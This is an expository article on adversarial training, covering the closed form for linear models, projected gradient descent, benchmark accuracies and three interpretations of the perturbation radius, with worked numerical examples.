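# Adversarial training in statistical models and the choice of perturbation radius

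## Adversarial perturbations and the training problem

Adversarial training fits a statistical model so that small, deliberate changes to its inputs do less damage to its predictions. Ordinary training picks the parameters that give the lowest average error on a set of examples. Adversarial training picks the parameters that give the lowest average error when an imagined opponent alters each example's input in the most harmful way possible within a set distance. Such an alteration is called a perturbation, and the set distance, written δ, is called the training radius or perturbation budget.

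Adversarial training became prominent through image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that neural networks classified correctly and changed the pixels by amounts almost too small to see. For every image they tried, they found a change that made the network give a wrong answer, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. Adversarial training remains one of the most effective and persistent defences against them, according to *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026). The same weakness appears in linear regression, where one can work out the effect of the radius by hand.

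### How small changes add up

A linear model multiplies each of m inputs by a coefficient and adds the results, so its prediction is xᵀβ = x₁β₁ + … + xₘβₘ. Suppose an attacker can shift every input up or down by at most r. The perturbation Δ then satisfies ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ r, where the ℓ∞ norm (the maximum norm) is the largest absolute entry of a vector. The prediction changes by Δᵀβ. To change it as much as possible, the attacker raises each input that has a positive coefficient by r and lowers each input that has a negative one by r. The terms then don't cancel, and the prediction changes by r(|β₁| + … + |βₘ|) = r‖β‖₁, where ‖β‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients.

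The limit applies to each input separately, but the effects of the changes add up across inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) illustrates this with digital images, which often store each pixel in 8 bits and so discard differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier should not react to changes that small. Yet if the coefficients of a linear score have average size a, an attacker who changes each of m pixels by r can shift the score by r × a × m, which grows with the number of pixels.

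In an example adapted from Ribeiro and Schön (2022), *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, a response y has variance 1, and each of 1,000 inputs equals y/√1000 plus independent noise with standard deviation 1/√1000, or about 0.032. A model that gives every input the coefficient 1/√1000 largely averages out the noise, and predicts y with a typical error of 0.032 and a mean squared error of 0.001. The ℓ1 norm of the coefficients is √1000, or 31.6, so an attacker who shifts each input by r = 0.01, about a third of the noise's standard deviation, can move the prediction by 0.316. This is ten times the typical error, and it raises the mean squared error to about 0.117. Random shifts of plus or minus 0.01 would mostly cancel, and would typically move the prediction by only 0.01.

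Ribeiro and Schön use the example to show that, as inputs are added, ordinary error can fall to zero while error under attack grows without limit. Some of that growth comes from the set-up, because each input gets smaller as their number rises while r stays fixed. With 100,000 inputs, an r of 0.01 would be three times the noise in each one. If r shrinks in proportion to the inputs, the shift stays at 0.316 however many there are. The ordinary error still goes to zero, so the gap between the two remains.

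### Two risks, two radii and the training problem

The standard risk of a model is its expected loss on new, unperturbed data. For squared error,

R(β) = E[(y − xᵀβ)²].

The adversarial risk is the expected loss on new data when each input suffers the worst perturbation within a distance r:

R(β; r) = E[ max{ (y − (x + Δ)ᵀβ)² : ‖Δ‖ ≤ r } ].

In the example, the standard risk is 0.001 and the adversarial risk at r = 0.01 is 0.117. The attack radius r is how far an attacker can move the inputs once the model is in use. The analyst chooses the training radius δ beforehand. Many papers use one symbol for both, but the definitions don't require them to be equal.

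With n training examples, adversarial training solves

min over β of (1/n) Σᵢ max{ L(xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ, β) : ‖Δᵢ‖ ≤ δ }.

This is a min–max problem. In the inner maximisation, an attacker who knows β chooses the perturbation that maximises the loss, separately for each example. In the outer minimisation, the analyst chooses β knowing that the attacker will respond to it. The attacker can change the inputs xᵢ but not the responses yᵢ.

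The analyst has to specify a loss L, a norm ‖·‖ and a radius δ. The loss defines what counts as an error, for instance squared error in regression. The norm measures the size of a perturbation, and the radius sets the maximum size allowed. Whether a perturbation is small depends on the norm. The attack in the example has size 0.01 in the ℓ∞ norm but 0.316 in the ℓ2 norm (ordinary straight-line length), which is more than a fifth of the typical length of the whole input vector. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the norm and the radius together as part of what a robustness claim must specify.

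### The closed form for linear models

For a linear model the inner maximisation has an exact solution, and the dual norm supplies it. The dual of a norm ‖·‖ is

‖β‖∗ = max{ uᵀβ : ‖u‖ ≤ 1 },

the furthest that a perturbation of size 1 can move a linear prediction. The calculation with 1,000 inputs showed that the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, because the attacker's best direction is then that of β itself. In general the dual of ℓp is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Hölder's inequality gives the bound |Δᵀβ| ≤ ‖Δ‖p ‖β‖q, and some perturbation always attains it.

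| Norm that limits the attacker | Most harmful perturbation of size r | Dual norm | Shift in the 1,000-input example, r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Every input moves by r, in the direction of its coefficient's sign | ℓ1 | 0.316 |
| ℓ2 | Inputs move in proportion to their coefficients | ℓ2 | 0.01 |
| ℓ1 | One input with the largest coefficient takes the whole of r | ℓ∞ | 0.0003 |

Now take one training example and write e = y − xᵀβ for its residual, the part of the response that the model fails to predict. A perturbation changes the residual to e − Δᵀβ. The vector Δ may have thousands of entries, but it affects the loss only through the single number t = Δᵀβ. As Δ ranges over all perturbations of size up to δ, t takes every value between −δ‖β‖∗ and +δ‖β‖∗. The squared residual (e − t)² is largest when t is as big as possible and opposite in sign to e. Therefore

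max{ (y − (x + Δ)ᵀβ)² : ‖Δ‖ ≤ δ } = (|y − xᵀβ| + δ‖β‖∗)².

With a residual of 0.5, a dual norm of 2 and δ = 0.1, the loss on the example rises from 0.25 to 0.49. If the model fits the example perfectly, the loss rises from 0 to 0.04.

Averaging over the training set and multiplying out the square gives

(1/n) Σᵢ eᵢ² + 2δ‖β‖∗ · (1/n) Σᵢ |eᵢ| + δ²‖β‖∗².

The first term is ordinary least squares. The other two grow with the coefficients, much like the penalties in lasso and ridge regression, two standard methods for keeping coefficients small. The middle term multiplies the norm by the average absolute residual, so it penalises large coefficients more when the model fits badly. The expression is convex in β, and standard software can minimise it without computing the adversarial perturbations.

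The same algebra applies to new data, where Ribeiro and Schön show that the adversarial risk lies between R(β) + r²‖β‖∗² and twice that amount. In the example, the bounds are 0.101 and 0.202, and the true value is 0.117. An analyst can therefore judge roughly how fragile a linear model is from its standard risk and the size of its coefficients.

Squared error is not essential to the argument. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, extend it to any convex loss, since a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the two ends. In classification, with labels y of −1 or +1, the relevant quantity is the margin y·xᵀβ, which is positive when the model is right and larger when it is right by more. If the loss ℓ falls as the margin grows, the attacker's best move is to cut the margin by δ‖β‖∗:

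max{ ℓ(y(x + Δ)ᵀβ) : ‖Δ‖ ≤ δ } = ℓ(y·xᵀβ − δ‖β‖∗).

For logistic regression under ℓ∞ perturbations, the adversarial loss becomes log(1 + exp(−y·xᵀβ + δ‖β‖₁)). *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) starts from this loss. A correct classification stays correct under every allowed perturbation when the margin exceeds δ‖β‖∗.

Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that because the penalty sits inside the loss, it nearly disappears once the model classifies an example by a wide margin. The logistic loss is almost flat there. An ordinary ℓ1 penalty is added outside the loss and does not fade in this way. The adversarial penalty fades only if the model can reach wide margins. They warn that when the model already fits poorly, adversarial training makes the fit worse.

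### Why neural networks have no such formula

The derivation worked because the perturbation entered the loss only through Δᵀβ, with the same β everywhere. A neural network has no fixed β because its sensitivity to each pixel changes with the image, so the most harmful direction at the original image may not be the most harmful a short distance away. The loss can have many separate peaks within the allowed ball, and no general formula gives the highest. Szegedy and colleagues called the exact search for the nearest adversarial example a hard problem and approximated it numerically instead.

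Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, explored these peaks by starting a gradient-based search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks lay far apart but had very similar heights, which is good evidence that a numerical search usually finds a perturbation close to the worst that searches of this type can reach. They acknowledge that this does not rule out a rare higher peak.

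The worst-case loss still has an approximate formula when the radius δ is very small. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (Xie and Huo, 2025) shows that for smooth losses the average worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss, plus δ times the average dual norm of the loss's gradient with respect to the input, plus a remainder that vanishes faster than δ. The faster the gradient changes, the smaller δ must be for the remainder to be negligible, and in networks the gradient can change quickly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks along the line from an image to its adversarial version. The two images lay on different linear pieces of the function, and the network was markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This is evidence against the view of Goodfellow and colleagues that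 networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, although their calculation for linear models is still correct.

Kernel methods, which fit a linear model to transformed inputs, fall in between. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) obtains a closed form by letting the attacker perturb the transformed features. If the attacker perturbs the original inputs instead, the inner problem is generally intractable. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) calls training against input perturbations an open problem and minimises an upper bound on the loss. This bound guards against more than the attacker can do, while a numerical search in a neural network may miss the worst case and guard against less.

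### Origins

The mathematics of adversarial training predates the interest in attacks, and Mądry and colleagues trace the min–max idea back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The closed form resembles earlier results on least squares with unreliable measurements. In *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties*, Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues (1997) assumed that the whole table of inputs contained an error of at most a known size. They showed that the largest possible length of the residual vector equals its ordinary length, plus the error bound times the ℓ2 norm of the coefficients, plus a constant for errors in the responses. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) independently solved a similar problem in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data* and interpreted the result as a form of regularisation, meaning a penalty that keeps the coefficients small.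 In both papers, the errors were flaws in data already collected rather than changes made by an attacker. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) later showed in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* that adversarial training of a linear regression is exactly robust least squares with a separate error limit for each observation.

The attacker entered this literature through work on spam filtering. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled filtering as a game in which spammers alter their messages to get past a filter and the filter's designer anticipates the alterations. Each change had a cost, and the spammer made changes only while they cost less than the value of getting through. Later work would limit the attacker with a radius instead. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained classifiers to cope with the loss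 of input features after training, as when a sensor fails.

After finding adversarial examples in deep networks, Szegedy and colleagues also tried training on them. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a small network's error on ordinary test images fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with a conventional penalty on its weights. They saw the gain only when they perturbed the network's internal layers as well as its inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow search for perturbations with a single step along the sign of the gradient, which takes little computation. Training with this method cut a network's error on perturbed digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2%, much as the linear example would suggest. Mądry and colleagues then based their approach on the min–max problem. They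 aimed to guarantee robustness to every perturbation in a stated set, whereas earlier defences had often targeted particular known attacks.

### A hedge, and three ways to set its size

Adversarial training trades higher error on clean inputs for lower error on attacked ones. Suppose the earlier example with 1,000 faint inputs also includes one strong input, equal to y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. A model that uses only the strong input, with a coefficient of 1, has a standard risk of 0.04, forty times that of the model built on the faint inputs. But its ℓ1 norm is 1 instead of 31.6, and under attack at r = 0.01 its risk rises only to 0.043, while the other model's rises to 0.117. Given enough data and a choice between these two models, adversarial training at δ = 0.01 selects the strong-input model. This adds 0.039 to the expected squared error on each clean prediction and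 removes 0.074 on each attacked one, so it lowers the average squared error only if attackers reach at least a little over a third of the inputs.

The min–max problem does not include that proportion and assumes that every input is attacked. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed loss, which amounts to assuming that half of all inputs are attacked. Adversarial training does not always increase the error on clean inputs. Their network's error on clean digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

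The radius δ determines how much protection adversarial training gives, and researchers interpret it in three ways. Mądry and colleagues treat it as a limit on the changes an attacker could make, so the analyst should set it by asking what those changes are. Xie and Huo study it as a regularisation parameter, meant to improve the estimate of β, and recommend that it shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the sample grows. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, place adversarial training within a family of methods that minimise the worst expected loss over all data distributions close to the observed one, so that δ measures how far the true distribution may lie from the sample. These interpretations can lead to very different choices of δ on the same dataset. For example, a larger sample is a reason to reduce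 δ if it is a regularisation parameter, but not if it describes what an attacker can change.

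## The radius as a description of the attacker

An analyst who expects tampering has to state what the attacker can change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the model. Security researchers call this a threat model. Mądry and colleagues write it as a set of permitted perturbations around each input, and in their experiments the set is an ℓ∞ ball. If an attacker can shift each sensor reading by up to 0.5 units, the radius δ is 0.5. The analyst gets that number by studying sensors and attackers, so it doesn't depend on the sample.

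A network's accuracy under attack depends on the attacker's knowledge as well as the radius. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, an adversarially trained network classified 46% of images correctly when the attacker could compute its gradients and 64% when the attacker had no direct access to it.

### What the training objective guarantees

Each term in the objective is the largest loss that any perturbation within δ can cause on one training example. If training ends with the objective at a value v, an attacker who stays within δ cannot push the average training loss above v, whatever method they use.

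For a classifier, the bound also limits the number of errors. The usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. When the model picks a wrong class, that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least log 2, or 0.693. If v is 0.07, permitted attacks can cause errors on at most 0.07/0.693 of the training examples, or about 10%. The same limit holds for every attacker with a smaller reach, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one.

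The bound applies only to the training data, and the model may do worse on new inputs. It also requires the true maximum of each loss, so v is too low whenever a numerical search in a neural network misses the worst case.

This argument does not depend on the sample size n, so more data is no reason to shrink δ. Work on images follows this logic. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) add up to 50 million synthetic images to the 50,000 real training images of CIFAR-10 and keep δ at 8/255 throughout. If they had shrunk the radius in proportion to 1/√n, as Xie and Huo recommend for estimation, a thousandfold increase in data would have reduced it to about a quarter of one grey level.

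### The robust target and the slope example

With a fixed radius, more data brings the estimator closer to the minimiser of the adversarial risk, which generally differs from the true coefficient. A regression with one input is enough to show this.

Let Y = X + ε, where X and the noise ε are independent standard normal variables, and predict Y by βX. The residual is (1 − β)X + ε. It is normal with mean zero and variance s² = 1 + (1 − β)², and its average absolute value is cs, where c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798. The worst-case squared error for one example is (|e| + δ|β|)², as the closed form for linear models gives. Averaging it, for β ≥ 0, yields

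R(β; δ) = s² + 2cδβs + δ²β².

Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the best slope:

1 − β = cδ(2 − 3β + 2β²)/s + δ²β.

The left side is the gain in fit from a slightly larger slope, and the right side is the added exposure to attack. At β = 0 the condition becomes 1 = √2·cδ, which holds when δ = √π/2, or about 0.886. From that radius onwards, any positive slope adds more exposure than it gains in fit. For smaller radii, one can solve the equation numerically.

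| δ | Best slope | Its clean squared error | Its error under attack at r = δ | Error of slope 1 under the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.917 | 1.007 | 1.162 | 1.170 |
| 0.5 | 0.517 | 1.233 | 1.758 | 2.048 |
| 0.886 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3.200 |

With unlimited data, adversarial training at δ = 0.5 gives a slope of 0.517, although Y rises by 1 on average for each unit of X. This slope is a badly wrong estimate of the effect of X, but it gives the lowest prediction error under attack, 1.758 compared with 2.048 for the slope fitted at δ = 0. Training at δ = 0.5 instead of 0 raises the error on clean inputs by 0.233 and lowers the error on attacked inputs by 0.290, so it reduces the average error only if attackers reach more than about 45% of inputs.

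### Estimating the robust target from data

Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, ask how quickly an estimator can approach such a target. Their inputs are Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, and an ℓ2 radius limits the attacker. They compare the attacked prediction with xᵀβ₀, the part of the response that the true coefficients β₀ explain, and leave out the noise. With d² = (β − β₀)ᵀΣ(β − β₀), their risk is

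d² + 2cδd‖β‖₂ + δ²‖β‖₂².

Apart from the noise variance, this is the error an attacker can cause if they see the inputs but cannot foresee the noise in the response. The attacker in the slope example knew Y, which makes a large difference. Against the less informed attacker, slope 1 remains optimal until δ reaches 0.798, and the best slope falls to zero only at 1.253. At δ = 0.5, the hedged slope of 0.517 does worse against this attacker than slope 1, with an expected squared error of 1.499 rather than 1.25.

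Near the true coefficient, a slight reduction in the slope immediately lowers exposure to an attacker who knows the noise and barely worsens the fit. If the attacker does not know the noise, the same reduction creates a predictable error that the attacker can enlarge, and below the threshold radius this harm outweighs the gain. The informed attacker suits many classification problems, since a spammer, for example, knows that a message is spam. Someone who tampers with the inputs to a forecast usually cannot know how the outcome will differ from the forecast.

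The minimiser of their risk has the form

β*(δ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σβ₀,

where λ depends on δ, Σ and β₀. It is zero up to a lower threshold and infinite beyond an upper one, and in between it shrinks β₀ most in the directions where the inputs vary least. Xing and colleagues turn this into a two-stage estimator. The analyst first estimates β₀ and Σ by standard methods, with no attacker involved, and then puts both estimates into the risk formula and minimises it. Adversarial training works directly on the worst-case training loss and makes no use of known structure. The two-stage method can use it in the first stage, for instance by estimating β₀ with the lasso when only a few inputs matter.

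With p inputs and no special structure, the two-stage estimator's expected squared distance from the target falls in proportion to p/n, and no estimator has a better worst-case rate. If only s coefficients differ from zero, the rate has two parts:

sσ² log(p)/n + v² n^(−2α/(2α+1)).

Here σ² is the noise variance, v² is the variance of the response, and α measures how quickly the correlation between inputs fades as they get farther apart in a given order. The first part is the usual error from estimating a sparse coefficient vector. With 200 examples and 300 inputs, 10 of which matter, s log(p)/n is 0.29, while p/n is 1.5. The second part is the error from estimating Σ. It remains even when the responses contain no noise, although ordinary regression could then recover β₀ exactly. Extra examples without responses carry information about Σ, so they reduce only this second part.

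Their simulations agree with the theory. With the same 300 inputs and 200 examples, and δ = 1, the lowest possible risk was 0.785. The two-stage estimator had a risk of 1.141 when it started from the lasso and 1.583 when it started from least squares. Giving it the true Σ, as if unlabelled data were unlimited, lowered the lasso version's risk to 0.994. With 50 inputs that all mattered and 300 examples, the lasso version had a lower risk than the least squares version at δ = 0.5 but about the same risk at δ = 0.8, so the benefit depends on the true model being sparse.

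The shrinkage formula applies only to ℓ2 attacks. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) gives a two-stage estimator for every attack norm, whose risk is at most about 1.11 times the optimum, plus a term for first-stage errors.

### Projected gradient descent

In a neural network, the analyst has to search for the worst perturbation. The standard search is projected gradient descent, which for an ℓ∞ attacker runs as follows:

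1. Add a random perturbation from inside the ball to the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, holding the network fixed.
3. Move each pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has moved more than δ from its original to the edge of the permitted range, and keep all values between black and white. This is the projection.
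5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

One round is xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y, β))), where Π is the projection onto the ball of radius δ around the original input. The method is called descent because it minimizes the negative of the loss. A common setting for CIFAR-10 is ten rounds with α = 2/255 and δ = 8/255. A pixel with an original value of 100 might start at 103 and climb to 105 and then 107. The next step would take it to 109, but the projection returns it to 108. Ten steps can cover 20 grey levels and the ball is only 16 wide, so a pixel that starts on the wrong side of the ball can still reach the other side.

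The outer minimisation then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images, and the search begins again on the next batch. Danskin's theorem supports treating the perturbation as fixed during this update. For a smooth loss with a single worst perturbation, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the ordinary gradient at that perturbation. The repeated searches add a lot of computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the computation for a training iteration with a ten-step search at nine times that of an ordinary one.

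A single large step would take less computation, but it can fail at larger radii. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports one-step training on CIFAR-10 at several radii. At 4/255, the simplest version kept 61.58% accuracy under attack. At 16/255, its accuracy was 74.61% on clean images but 0% under attack, because the network had learned to withstand only the single-step attack. Modified one-step methods avoided this collapse, with accuracies of 22.50% and 25.89% at the same radius.

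Adversarial training can also fail when the classifier is fully retrained between attacks. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, by Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, studies this process for a linear classifier. Suppose an input averages +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, and δ is 0.2. The attacker can reverse the two averages, so the retrained classifier reverses the sign of its coefficient, and the attacker reverses the averages again. With many such inputs the process may never settle. In one simulation it produced a classifier with perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. The game's equilibrium gives zero weight to every input whose average is no larger than δ, and so does minimising the closed-form loss directly. Training a network usually involves only a small step between attacks, so the result does not carry over directly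 to networks.

### Customary image radii and current accuracy

Early researchers gave reasons for the radii they used on images. In their best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.007, the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network converts it to real numbers. For handwritten digits, they used 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, because nearly all the pixels are either ink or no ink and people can still read the digits after changes of that size.

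Neither reason leads to 8/255, the usual radius for CIFAR-10, which allows changes eight times as large as the recording precision. Researchers keep using it largely so that they can compare results. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, tests CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 and models for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, at 4/255. Mądry and colleagues wanted the permitted set to capture perceptual similarity, and 8/255 is a rough proxy for that. It does not describe any particular attacker, so a practitioner who copies it has not justified the radius with a threat model.

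Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the accuracy of the most robust RobustBench models under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks:

| Images | Norm and radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

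The higher figure for ℓ2 partly reflects a weaker attacker. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

These models date from 2024, and newer results improve clean accuracy more than robust accuracy. Huang and colleagues reach 95.13% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 72.03% under attack at 8/255, compared with 94.35% and 71.31% for a 2025 method on the same type of network. Their most robust ImageNet model scores 76.30% on clean images and 56.42% under attack. Robust accuracy has risen from the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 as networks have grown and training data has greatly increased, most of it synthetic. Robust accuracy also depends heavily on r. The CIFAR-10 network that scores 72.03% at 8/255 scores 91.74% when the attacker can change each pixel value by at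 most 2/255.

### Attacks outside the ball

Real attackers need not stay within a norm bound. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels completely and leaves the others alone. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests this kind of attack on CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. When the attacker could change any 20 of the 1,024 pixels, the accuracy of two of the networks fell to about 3%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that leading models also remain vulnerable to shifted and rotated images. Robustness within the ball does not make a network categorize images as people do either, as the title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) states. That paper tests four ImageNet models trained at 4/255 and 17 others.

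Defenders of the threat-model view can answer that the bound covered only the stated set, and that the min–max problem can be posed with other sets. A network trained against sparse changes kept roughly a third of its accuracy in the 20-pixel test, ten times as much as the ℓ∞ networks. *Auto-ART* (2026) also recommends testing a model under several norms before relying on it, to expose failures that testing under a single norm would miss. The bound holds against every method within the set, but both answers assume that the analyst can predict the important attacks when choosing the sets or norms.

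An attacker's budget is harder to forecast for text, because replacing a word is a discrete change and there is no natural scale for judging whether "not" is a small or a large edit. Analysts commonly set the budget in embedding space instead. A language model first converts each word or word fragment into a vector, called an embedding, and the analyst can let the attacker move that vector by up to δ. Gradients exist in embedding space, so projected gradient descent works as it does for images. The ball of radius δ then covers every substitution whose embedding lies within δ of the original.

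The ball only loosely matches the attacks that people can carry out. Most points in it correspond to no word, so training guards against inputs that nobody can type. Training can also miss attacks that add a sentence or rewrite a request, because these changes can move the input outside the ball.

An embedding budget also has no fixed unit. Multiplying all of a model's embeddings by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves its predictions unchanged, but makes a given δ a tenth as large relative to the embeddings. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this happen in image networks, where perturbing the internal layers caused their values to become very large. The analyst therefore has to fix the scale of the embeddings or measure δ relative to it. Even then, the analyst has to check which text edits δ permits before using it to describe a real attacker.

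### Perturbations that change the right answer

Adversarial training assumes that the correct response stays the same everywhere within δ of the input, which limits how large δ can be. If two inputs with different labels lie within 2δ of each other, an attacker can move both to the midpoint, where any classifier must be wrong about at least one of them. For handwritten digits with pixels of 0 or 1, the limit under ℓ∞ is 0.5, since an attacker with that radius can turn every digit into the same uniform grey.

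Attacks at customary radii can change a photograph so much that its original label no longer fits. Attacks at 8/255 defeated Bartoldson and colleagues' best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to classify the attacked versions. The researchers counted an image as valid if two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By that standard, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the human judges chose the same wrong label as the network, which suggests that the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class.

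The judges were few and belonged to the team, and some of the original images were hard to recognise before any attack. But the judges were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean versions, so the attack itself caused many of their errors. Removing the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Label changes thus account for a little over a quarter of the model's failures. In the other 1,902, the model was wrong about an image that still met the standard for its original label.

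They propose removing such images from the benchmark and designing attacks that respect the correct label. Their preliminary results show that training attacks can also produce invalid images, in which case the network learns from wrong labels. Even an analyst who accepts the threat-model argument may therefore need a δ smaller than the attacker's full reach, at least where the attacker can change what an input truly shows. A smaller radius may also be right for inputs that resemble another class, but using a single δ for the whole dataset does not allow this.

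### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The min–max problem assumes that the attacker always finds the most harmful perturbation. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) instead aim for probabilistic robustness, the probability that a classifier stays correct when its input is randomly perturbed according to a chosen distribution. They use a Gaussian, whose spread takes the place of δ.

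Zhang and colleagues' method searches for harmful perturbations of each image and gives the worst of them less weight, in proportion to exp(−κL), where L is the loss and κ is a positive constant. With κ = 1 and losses of 0.5, 1 and 3, the weights are 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05. The weighted loss is 0.80, compared with a plain average of 1.5 and a worst case of 3. They report that training this way consistently improves probabilistic robustness.

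They justify the method with a lower bound that contains several information-theoretic terms. Most of these cancel when one writes them out, and what remains implies

probability of a correct answer ≥ 1 − (average loss under random perturbations)/log 2.

This is the random counterpart of the earlier bound on training errors, and it averages over perturbations instead of taking the maximum. The search favours harmful perturbations, and the weights correct for this, so the method in effect estimates the loss under random noise.

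Random noise is a sensible model of a faulty sensor or a poor connection, but not of an attacker who can search for harmful perturbations. In the regression with 1,000 faint inputs, chosen shifts had about thirty times the effect of random ones of the same size. A classifier can be correct for 99.9% of random perturbations and still fail on one that an attacker finds in ten gradient steps. If the attacker has less information and cannot, for example, foresee the noise in a response, the analyst can still assume the worst case but limit what the attacker knows, as Xing and colleagues do in their definition of risk.

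## The radius as regularisation: what it does to a fixed dataset

Adversarial training can be useful even when nobody will tamper with the inputs. The closed form penalises large coefficients through the term δ‖β‖∗, so an analyst can use δ to control how closely a model follows its training data, like the penalty weight λ in the Lasso and ridge regression. In 2023, Ribeiro and colleagues studied this effect in linear regression by fixing a dataset and following the fitted coefficients as δ rose from zero. When there are more inputs than observations, the solution fits the data exactly for every δ up to a first threshold. It then shrinks, and from a second threshold onwards it is exactly zero.

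### Two observations and three inputs

Take a dataset with two observations. The first has inputs x₁ = (1, 0, 0) and response 2, and the second has inputs x₂ = (0, 1, 0) and response 1. Under ℓ∞ perturbations the closed form gives the objective

½(|2 − b₁| + δs)² + ½(|1 − b₂| + δs)², where s = |b₁| + |b₂| + |b₃|.

The third input is zero in both observations, so the best value of b₃ is 0, since any other value would increase s without changing the fit. An exact fit needs b₁ = 2 and b₂ = 1.

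Suppose we start from the exact fit and lower b₁ and b₂ by the same amount h. Each residual grows from 0 to h, while s falls by 2h, so each bracket changes by (1 − 2δ)h. If δ is below 0.5, the brackets grow and the exact fit is better. If δ is above 0.5, they shrink at a constant rate until b₂ reaches zero at h = 1. The solution therefore jumps from (2, 1, 0) to about (1, 0, 0) as δ passes 0.5. When δ equals 0.5, every point on the line between the two is optimal.

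Beyond 0.5 only b₁ is left, and minimising (2 − (1 − δ)b₁)² + (1 + δb₁)² gives

b₁ = (2 − 3δ)/((1 − δ)² + δ²).

| δ | Fitted coefficients | Mean squared error on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0, below 0.5 | (2, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Just above 0.5 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 0.55 | (0.693, 0, 0) | 1.35 |
| 0.6 | (0.385, 0, 0) | 1.80 |
| 0.65 | (0.092, 0, 0) | 2.32 |
| 2/3 or more | (0, 0, 0) | 2.5 |

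An analyst who takes δ from a threat model should know where that value falls in such a table. On this dataset, training against an attacker with δ = 0.1 gives the same model as training with δ = 0.4, and training with δ = 0.7 gives a model whose predictions don't depend on its inputs.

### The interpolation threshold

Let X be the table of inputs, with one row for each of n observations and one column for each of p inputs. A coefficient vector β interpolates the data if it fits every training response exactly, so that Xβ = y. If p exceeds n and no row of X is a linear combination of the others (X has full row rank), infinitely many coefficient vectors interpolate the data. The minimum-norm interpolator β̂ is the one with the smallest ‖β‖∗. At δ = 0 all interpolators have the same training loss, but at any positive δ below the threshold, adversarial training selects β̂.

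The threshold comes from a second optimisation problem, the dual of the search for β̂:

maximise αᵀy subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1,

where ‖·‖ is the norm that limits the attacker. The maximum equals ‖β̂‖∗. Each entry of the solution α̂ is a price, the rate at which the norm needed for an exact fit rises with the corresponding response. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that β̂ minimises the adversarial training objective if and only if

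0 < δ ≤ δ̄, where δ̄ = 1/(n‖α̂‖∞).

In the example, raising either response by one unit adds one unit to the ℓ1 norm of the exact fit. This rate of 1 gives δ̄ = 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5.

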